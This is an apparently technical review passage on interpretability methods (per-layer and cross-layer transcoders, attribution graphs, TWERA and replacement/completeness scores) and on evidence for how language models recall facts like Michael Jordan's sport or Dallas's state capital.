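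In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a test on one prompt shows a feature for Polish surnames activating a later feature. The test doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires when the later one doesn't. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general number, but that number doesn't describe any particular prompt.

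### A transcoder for one layer

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same form as an MLP layer, with many more units:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the vector that the MLP layer receives. Each row of W_enc is a feature's encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates. The matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by the activation and adds to the output. Training minimises

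‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the transcoder imitates the layer. The second adds up the activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse.

The nonlinearity is now inside the features. Only the residual stream lies between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one, and the residual stream just adds. At a given token, feature i therefore contributes directly to the preactivation of a later feature j by

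zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j. The dot product is fixed once training ends, and only the activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. A pair of autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer has no such fixed weight, because the slope between them changes with the prompt.

The fixed weights can help identify what a feature responds to without any text. The dot product of the feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". In nine tests, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a randomly chosen feature responds to without reading the text that activates it. They traced one feature back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, and correctly guessed that it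 fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing an MLP layer's output with a transcoder's harmed predictions no more than using an autoencoder of similar sparsity, and often less. The researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have favored the transcoders. In a blind comparison, 41 of 50 transcoder features were interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

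A transcoder feature has the same form as a neuron, so the parallelogram rule also applies to it. If the feature reads names directly, it can't activate for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also activating for Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan. In an MLP layer, such errors can cancel across many neurons, but the sparsity penalty discourages this in a transcoder. Giving an entity its own feature avoids the errors and adds little to the penalty, so training encourages a transcoder to learn entity features even if the original layer has no equivalent.

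Some transcoders also include a linear shortcut from input to output. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which documents a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, defines this skip transcoder as

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x,

where f holds the feature activations. The idea is that part of what an MLP layer does is linear, so the features needn't spend capacity on it. The shortcut can't compute the AND of two names, which leaves that part of the lookup to the features.

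In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that skip transcoders damaged predictions less than ordinary ones and had more interpretable features at all three dictionary sizes they tried. Their advantage for tracing paths is less clear. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint replication by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that the skip connection reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2 but didn't make the model's graphs more complete. They suspect that the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the skip connection helped somewhat on balance.

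### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

A JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and then passes the input on unchanged. The reconstruction of a layer's MLP output adds up what every feature up to that layer writes there:

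ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ≤ℓ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k).

Training minimises the error over all layers at once, plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ(ℓ)),

where dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If c‖dᵢ‖ is 1, an activation of 2 costs 0.96 and an activation of 10 costs 1.00, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Including ‖dᵢ‖ stops the transcoder from avoiding the penalty with tiny activations and huge decoder vectors.

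The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Such chains are common because the residual stream grows across layers, so the model has to keep amplifying information to stop later additions from drowning it out. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. For a capital-analogy prompt, they cut the average path from the prompt to the answer from 3.7 links to 2.3.

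The shorter path is easier to read, but its steps no longer match the original model's. This matters for factual recall, which took about six to eight layers in the models Hochman and colleagues tested but could appear as a single link in a CLT. A CLT is also much larger than a PLT. The ratio of their decoder weights is about half the model's number of layers, or roughly 18 for a 36-layer model.

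### Building an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder produces a replacement model. If this model runs on its own, each layer's errors enter the next layer's input and build up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers correct these errors to study a single prompt. They record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed, then add back at every layer whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The corrected model's activations match the original's exactly on that prompt.

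When attention and normalisation are fixed, the computation between one feature and the next is linear. The drawback of fixing attention is that the graph can show what a head carried from "Jordan" to "of", but not why the head attended to "Jordan".

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, and the likely next tokens. It also has an error node for each layer and position to hold the correction. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward to an error node stops there.

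The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

To see how this works, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. A "Michael Jordan" feature reads from layer 1, has an activation of 2, and writes in the direction (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5) at layer 2. A "basketball" feature at the same token reads from layer 3 with the encoder vector (0.6, 0.2). Ignoring normalisation,

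w = (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1,

so the edge is 2 × 1 = 2. If an error node contributes −0.5 and nothing else contributes, the basketball feature's preactivation is 1.5, and the feature fires if its threshold is lower than that.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these scaled edges, then

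B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other one, through paths of any length. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

The result can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features that play the same role into supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so researchers group the three features into one supernode.

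Ameisen and colleagues do this grouping by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. They group features partly because single features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A box labelled "Michael Jordan" in a diagram may stand for several features, some of which also respond to other things.

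### How much of the path is error

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. In the small example, the basketball feature receives 2 from the Michael Jordan feature and −0.5 from an error node, so, ignoring signs, 80% of its input comes from a feature. Suppose also that the Michael Jordan feature gets 90% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 10% from error nodes, and that the answer "basketball" gets all of its input from the basketball feature.

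The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Here it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72.

The completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from errors, and then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The answer itself and the basketball feature both have a weight of 1, and the Michael Jordan feature has a weight of 0.8, so completeness is

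(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.90.

Long paths lower the replacement score much more than they lower completeness. If errors supplied 10% of the input at each of ten consecutive steps, completeness would be 0.90 but the replacement score would be 0.35.

This helps explain the difference between the two kinds of transcoder. For one prompt from a patent text, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness for the CLT (0.80) and the PLTs (0.78), but a replacement score of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. Across all their prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change.

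Pruned nodes count as errors, so pruning a graph to make it readable lowers its completeness score. On one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

### How well the substitutes fit

Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for its 18-layer research model had 10 million features. It reconstructed the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5%, using an average of 88 active features per token, or about five per layer. When the CLT replaced all the MLP layers, with no correction for this error, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text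 would probably be higher.

Researchers outside Anthropic have since trained open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base at ByteDance. Their best method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all 36 layers combined, instead of using a penalty.

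| CLT | Features | Active per token | Error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | – | – |
| Draye and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | under 100 | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27% | 0.62 | 0.90 |

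The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and prompts differ and the scores depend on how many features are active. Another of Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs had an error of 32%, higher than their best one's, but reached a replacement score of 0.59 by using 452 features per token.

The error also varies a lot between layers. With the same number of active features in every layer, it was 5–12% in Qwen's first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. This is fairly encouraging for factual recall, since Hochman and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B has usually finished processing the name by about layer 8. But these errors are averages over all kinds of tokens, and could be much larger on rare names.

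Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. An obscure athlete might therefore have no feature, and much of the lookup for that athlete would end up in error nodes. Adding features reduces the error slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, doubling the dictionary reduced the error by about 11%, so halving the error would take about 76 times as many features if the trend continued.

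A smaller reconstruction error doesn't always mean a better account of the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. The pruned layers matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently makes little difference to the model's predictions. When Lindsey and colleagues trained skip PLTs to match GPT-2's predictions more closely, the predictions improved but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

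Transcoders had a clear advantage over single neurons on two-word phrases, which resemble names. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best single feature and the best single neuron for each of 1,500 phrases. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. They are unsure, however, how far the original model represents the features that transcoders add.

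### From one prompt to a table of facts

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but the claim that a model stores athletes' sports as a table of entity-to-attribute paths is about all athletes. The graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues call "execution traces", can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts in general.

The fixed weights between features are better suited to the larger claim, because they exist whether or not a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between two CLT features as

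V = (the sum of the source's decoder vectors at the layers before the target) · (the target's encoder vector).

In the small example, V is 1. V covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token, which is the relevant one for a lookup at "Jordan". Ideally, ranking every feature by its virtual weight to "plays basketball" would produce a list of basketball players.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference between the millions of features that share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions.

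In 2,560 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.02. If 10 million features had random decoder vectors, roughly 250 of them would have a dot product above 0.08 with the basketball feature's encoder vector by chance. A weight of 0.08 therefore wouldn't be enough to distinguish a real basketball player's feature from these chance matches.

An interference weight does no harm if the two features it connects are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. For memorised facts, though, never seeing two features active together is weak evidence that the weight between them is accidental. A feature for an obscure pitcher might not activate at all in that sample, so its real link to "baseball" would look the same as interference.

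To remove the clutter, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] ÷ E[a_t],

where E is an average over many tokens. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose the basketball feature is active on 100 tokens in the sample, always with an activation of 1:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation on those 100 tokens | TWERA |
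|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0.5 | 2 on 10 tokens | 0.10 |
| An obscure player | 0.5 | 2 on 1 token | 0.01 |
| Sports news | 0.05 | 3 on all 100 | 0.15 |
| Something unrelated | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature and makes many more of the game feature's top connections interpretable. But it also ranks "sports news" above Michael Jordan, although the weight for "sports news" is a tenth of Jordan's, and it nearly removes the obscure player, whose weight equals Jordan's. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that many extremely small virtual weights have a strong TWERA. The corrected list therefore partly reflects which topics occur together in text, and it would favour famous entities even if the model stored every athlete the same way.

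The method also handles inhibition poorly. If a basketball feature strongly suppresses a baseball feature, the two are rarely active together, so the correction shrinks the weight that causes the suppression.

The alternative is to study a narrow set of prompts and ignore every feature that isn't active on them. Ameisen and colleagues did this for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and could interpret most of the remaining links. For example, features that detect a 6 and a 9 as final digits feed into one for sums that end in 5. Because the prompts cover every such sum, they can't miss a relevant feature by leaving out its input. A list of athletes is never complete in that way, and any player left off the list could be missing from the table.

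## Feature paths found for recalled facts

Researchers have used transcoders to draw short feature paths for several recalled facts, including Michael Jordan's sport and the capital of the state containing Dallas. An entity-to-attribute path needs a feature that detects the entity, a feature that represents the attribute, and a link from the first to the second. Attribute features, such as those for basketball or Texas, appear in nearly every case. Entity features are less common and often respond to other things as well. The link has been tested least, because researchers usually draw and test it between groups of features that they assembled by hand.

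### Michael Jordan's sport

Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. They grouped the features by hand and drew a diagram with two main paths.

One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features about sport and to "say a sport" features, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name, in a group of features labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities", and leads to features that respond to discussion of basketball. These raise the score for basketball and lower the score for football. The model combines a general push towards sports with a specific push towards one of them, much as Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

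Some groups, including the one for Michael Jordan, also have edges directly to the answer. These edges pass through no other feature, so only attention heads can have carried the effect. It is unclear where the model stores the fact. An attention head might convert a representation of Jordan into output that favors basketball, in which case part of the association is in the attention weights, which transcoders don't replace. But a cross-layer feature can also write to later MLP outputs, so the Jordan features might themselves add information about basketball, which the head then copies.

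To test the diagram, the team suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but affected the other group comparatively little, as one would expect from two parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball features also had a large effect on the answer.

This is good evidence for the attribute features, since they respond to basketball in other text, they are active on this prompt, and the answer depends on them. The tests are weaker evidence for the link from the name to these features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention patterns fixed, a suppression experiment is nearly certain to confirm any direct link in the graph, because removing the first feature's output changes the second feature's input through the same fixed weights that produced the link. The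 effect further along, on the answer, is the informative result. But here the name group can also affect the answer through its direct edges, so the drop in the score doesn't show how much of the effect went through the basketball features.

### Inside the name group

The lookup itself should happen at the token "Jordan", and this is the least tidy part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that "a complex set of mechanisms" seems to contribute information about Jordan there. The group they drew as a single box contains:

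- features sensitive to the first name "Michael"
- a layer 1 feature that has already identified the pair "Michael Jordan"
- features for other celebrities
- features that fire on "Michael Jordan" and on unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

They included the last kind deliberately.

The layer 1 feature is the closest thing in the graph to the entity feature that Beckmann describes. The research model has no MLP in layer 0, so this feature is in the model's first MLP layer. It could compute the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan" in one step, like the hand-built neuron. It is less certain that the original model gets from this feature to basketball in one step. The feature can write to every later layer, so one link from it to basketball could represent work that the original model spreads over several MLP layers.

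The diagram also doesn't show how much the Michael Jordan feature contributes. The weight of an arrow between two groups is the sum of the edges from every feature in the first group, averaged over the features in the second. Suppose the name group has eight features and supplies 40% of the input to the basketball features. The Michael Jordan feature might supply all of that 40%, which would be an entity-to-attribute path. Or each of the eight might supply 5%, in which case the model would identify Jordan through a combination of features that each respond to other things too, much as several neurons together identify "social security". The arrow would be the same in both cases, and suppressing the whole group can't distinguish them.

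Ameisen and colleagues say this part of the graph agrees with the neuron study of athletes, and the two do have a lot in common. Both found clear units for a sport (the baseball neuron in Pythia and the basketball features here) and a mixture of mechanisms at the name. The main difference is that the graph has a layer 1 feature for the full name, while the neuron study found no sign of a unit for Michael Jordan.

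The two results are compatible because the models are different and a feature can combine many neurons. The strongest evidence against a Jordan unit in Pythia is that nine facts about him depend on mostly different neurons. The graph covers only one of those facts, his sport. Ameisen and colleagues also made graphs for French and Spanish versions of the sentence, but these cover the same fact. Graphs for Jordan's team, league and college would show whether the layer 1 feature leads to all of them, as an entity feature should.

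Entity features may have a second function that this graph omits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and found that features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. Recalling a fact evidently includes recognising that there is a fact to recall. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it doesn't show this step when the suppression succeeds.

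### An earlier study of the same sentence

Ameisen et al. cite a short study by their colleagues Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for the direct edges from the name to the answer. The study used a sparse autoencoder, rather than a transcoder, to reconstruct the residual stream at layer 9 of an 18-layer model.

The researchers ran the Michael Jordan prompt and scored every autoencoder feature at "Jordan" by

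attribution = a × (d · ∇L),

where a is the feature's activation, d is its decoder vector, and L is the score for "basketball" minus the score for "golf". The gradient ∇L measures how a small change to the residual stream at "Jordan" would affect that difference. Comparing two sports prevents features that promote sports in general from scoring highly.

One feature clearly ranked first, and the text that activates it most strongly includes "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The same method found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth, active on "Dodgers" and "Orioles", and a tennis feature for Serena Williams, active on "WTA". Finding each sport's direction took only one prompt, whereas training a probe would have required many labelled athletes.

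The researchers then found many attention heads that turn the basketball feature into a higher score for "basketball", with the top five in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads promoted baseball words when given the baseball feature and tennis words when given the tennis feature. They resemble L16H20, the head that reads off athletes' sports in Pythia, although more heads are involved here.

The study therefore provides evidence for the attribute feature and the attention step that follows. It can't show how the model got from the name to the sport, because an autoencoder at layer 9 describes the result of the lookup, not the layers that performed it.

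It did find a hint about the earlier steps in several features that responded to the ends of names, with top examples such as "Judas Priest", "John Cena" and "Carl Jung". These features contributed to the answers for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model needs the full name for the first two but associates tennis with "Serena" alone. To check, they replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith". The model's prediction stayed the same in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had contributed little, and got worse where it had contributed a lot.

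This is evidence that the model combines first names and surnames before layer 9. However, a feature shared by Judas Priest and Carl Jung marks the end of a name without identifying whose name it is. The researchers asked readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known path for a recalled fact has two steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

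In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a more direct association at once.

The team settled their labels and groups before running the suppression experiments, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

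They then replaced the attribute by suppressing the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activating California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although for places that aren't US states, the new features sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

The swap is the strongest single piece of evidence for an attribute feature. Changing only the intermediate state changed the answer to the right capital, so the model must use these features to represent the state. But the swap doesn't show how the model stores the capitals, because the later layers still have to look up California's capital. They could do that as easily with a dense table spread over thousands of neurons as with a single link from "California" to "Sacramento".

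The first step, from Dallas to Texas, is closer to looking up an athlete's sport. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, but experiments of this kind confirm such direct effects almost automatically. The change in the answer is better evidence because it shows that the model uses the Dallas features to identify the state, although the shortcut may account for part of the effect.

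In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the swap in an open model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21.

| Next token | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
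| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |

The top answer changed as expected, but only under a large intervention. Ameisen and colleagues say that interventions this large are often necessary, and suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. The result shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they alone normally determine it.

The graph that Hanna and colleagues published has six features in its Texas group, in layers from 4 to 20, all active at the token "Dallas". It has no group for Dallas itself, only the token. Unlike "Michael Jordan", "Dallas" is a single token in Gemma's vocabulary, so the model already has a separate vector for it in the embedding table. It doesn't have to combine a first name with a surname, the step that made the athletes' lookup so hard to interpret. A readable path from Dallas to Texas is therefore weak evidence about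 whether two-token names have readable paths.

In this case, readable groups don't depend on transcoders either. Arora and colleagues found matching groups among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

### One step or seven

The apparent path depended heavily on the tool in Ameisen and colleagues' analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". Their cross-layer transcoder collapsed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, found with per-layer transcoders, into features at layer 1.

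Merging the chain loses few lookup steps, since its features mainly amplify the same signal. Without merging, a researcher tracing backwards from the answer would get stuck if a per-layer dictionary lacked one of the seven features.

But the merged, cross-layer graph omits interactions that appear in the per-layer graph. There, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

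Both graphs contain an entity feature for Copenhagen and an attribute feature for Denmark, but they link the two differently. One shows a single step from the city to the country, while in the per-layer graph the country also strengthens the city. This feedback doesn't fit the idea of a single table lookup. However, the per-layer graph may also be wrong, since both graphs come from substitutes for the model. A direct test for the loop would be to suppress the Denmark feature in the original model and check whether the later Copenhagen features weaken.

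### A hundred capitals

Each case so far covers only one or a few prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) looked for the intermediate step in 100 prompts, again using Gemma 2 2B, with per-layer transcoders. Half of the prompts asked for the capital of the US state containing a place, such as Anchorage or the Grand Canyon, and half asked for the capital of the country containing a place, such as Mumbai.

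They automated the grouping with a language model, GPT-5 mini, which described each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into groups. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one group corresponded to the right state or country. People checked the other three and found that two contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none.

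Patel and colleagues also tested the groups with gentler interventions than the Texas swap. Setting a group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it. This held both for prompts Gemma had answered correctly and for prompts it had got wrong.

This is much stronger evidence than a single example because it shows that attribute features are common for this kind of question, not peculiar to Dallas. One weakness is that GPT-5 mini was given the prompt during labelling and can surely recall that Dallas is in Texas. It may therefore have been more likely to label a vague feature "Texas" than a person who didn't know the question. However, the interventions make it unlikely that many of the groups were imaginary.

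The study gives less information about the other parts of the path. The researchers checked for the state or country, not the city. One of their sample features looks like a good entity feature because it responds mostly to "Dallas" and more weakly to Texas and its counties, which makes it more specific than the Dallas neurons in Llama. But they don't report how many of the 100 places have such a feature. Their grouping also ignores the links between features and each feature's layer and position, so finding a Texas group doesn't show what activated it.

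The graphs were also small, with about 40 to 80 features each, because the researchers kept only the top features. These account for about 40% of the influence on the answer, compared with 80% under the usual setting. A readable intermediate step was nearly always among the strongest features, but the remaining 60% of the influence could come from a diffuse lookup.

### What a short diagram leaves out

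A diagram with seven boxes may not be sparse, because each box can hold any number of features. Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 Gemma graphs, including three for prompts about Michael Jordan's sport in different languages. They used two tests. In the first, a language model reads a group's description and must pick which of ten features belongs to the group. In the second, it must pick which five of ten passages activate features in the group.

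| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because the language model built them from the same kind of descriptions the test uses. All three groupings do about equally well on the second test. The hand-made groups are far more coherent than random ones, so they are not arbitrary.

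The number of features matters more for sparsity than the number of groups. The automatic method put six times as many features into its groups as people did, but needed only one or two more groups. The number of groups mostly reflects how many ideas a reader needs to follow the prompt, and is a poor measure of how many parts the model uses. A layer could spread its lookup over 200 features, and the diagram could still have only eight groups.

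Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the answer their simplified diagrams explain. They say they leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Hand grouping also makes it harder to compare prompts, because different features from the same category may be active in each prompt. Hanna and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine graphs for many prompts into one mechanism. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes replacing hand grouping with a method that sorts features by how they respond when the entities in the prompt change.

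Labels can also make it hard to tell entity features from attribute features. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two are active in many of the same places, but the first is part of the lookup and the second is its result. They noticed the mistake because they could check each feature on every sum, which isn't possible for names.

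The same confusion could easily affect facts. In Hanna and colleagues' graph for the Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt, the group labelled "basketball" includes features at the token "Jordan" in layers 1, 4, 7 and 21. The graph has no group for Michael Jordan. The layer 1 feature might mean that the model has associated the name with basketball almost immediately. Or it might respond to the names of certain players, which would make it part of the lookup even though the researchers grouped it with the answer. Their only intervention on this prompt suppressed the Spanish features, which switched the output to English, so it doesn't show which interpretation is right.

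### How the examples were chosen

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but warn that the cases are a biased sample.

The bias matters here because the researchers selected for readability, which is the property in dispute. Suppose a model recalled some facts through short paths, which tend to produce clear graphs, and others through a dense table, which tends to produce confusing ones. Researchers who published only the clear graphs would then always report short paths, whatever share of facts the model recalled that way.

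The other three quarters aren't evidence for dense tables either. A graph can fail because the interesting step happens in the attention patterns. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues also found that they often couldn't trace the important parts because of error nodes. Either a dense lookup or a dictionary that is too small could cause such errors.

Automatically searching many prompts reduces this problem but doesn't yet remove it. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had a language model select the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. One passage says that *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won the "Academy Award for Best", and the model continues with "Animated". In the graph, separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories are active at once. The readable part is again the set of possible answers, and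 the example doesn't show how the model connects this film with animation.

Even an accurate graph may show only one of the routes the model could use. It traces the computation on one prompt, so it wouldn't show an unused backup route, such as the second sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts.

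## Whether transcoders report the model's own mechanism

Every path in an attribution graph runs through a transcoder, so the graph describes how the transcoder gets from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". The original model may use different steps. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output, and different steps can produce the same output, just as different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this comparison to explain why researchers can't take mechanistic faithfulness for granted.

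Olah thinks interpretability researchers, including Olah, underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a vector contains. If its features are readable and add up to the right vector, the description may be awkward, but it won't mislead anyone. A transcoder describes how a layer turns one vector into another, and that description can be false even if it is readable and gives the right result. It can differ only so much from the model's own mechanism, though, because it has to match the model at every layer, after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.

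That limit gives less protection for memorised facts than for most other computations. A lookup table is a poor substitute for a layer that follows a rule, because the table fails on any input it doesn't list. Arbitrary facts follow no rule, so a table of names can reproduce the lookup as well as anything else. The sparsity penalty also favours such a table, whether or not the model has one.

### A feature that the model doesn't have

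Olah shows this happening in a case small enough to check. The layer takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each number in an input is either 0 or random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned almost exactly these two units per number. (This was with the tanh penalty that Anthropic uses for CLTs. With a penalty on the plain sum of activations, the transcoder learned messier duplicates.)

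Olah then made one input recur. The repeated input, p, is 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra unit that adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. The unit detects p and outputs p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The ordinary units for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on p. Nothing in the original layer treats p differently from other inputs, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer hadn't.

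This makes the transcoder sparser. On p, the correct solution uses three active units and the datapoint feature uses one. Both output the right answer on p, but they differ as soon as the input changes slightly. Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the dot product is 3, so the datapoint feature outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If the first number rises to 1.1, the real layer outputs 1.1, 1 and 1, but the datapoint feature outputs 1.1 in all three places. An attribution graph for p would trace the second output back to all three inputs, although in the real layer it depends on only one of them.

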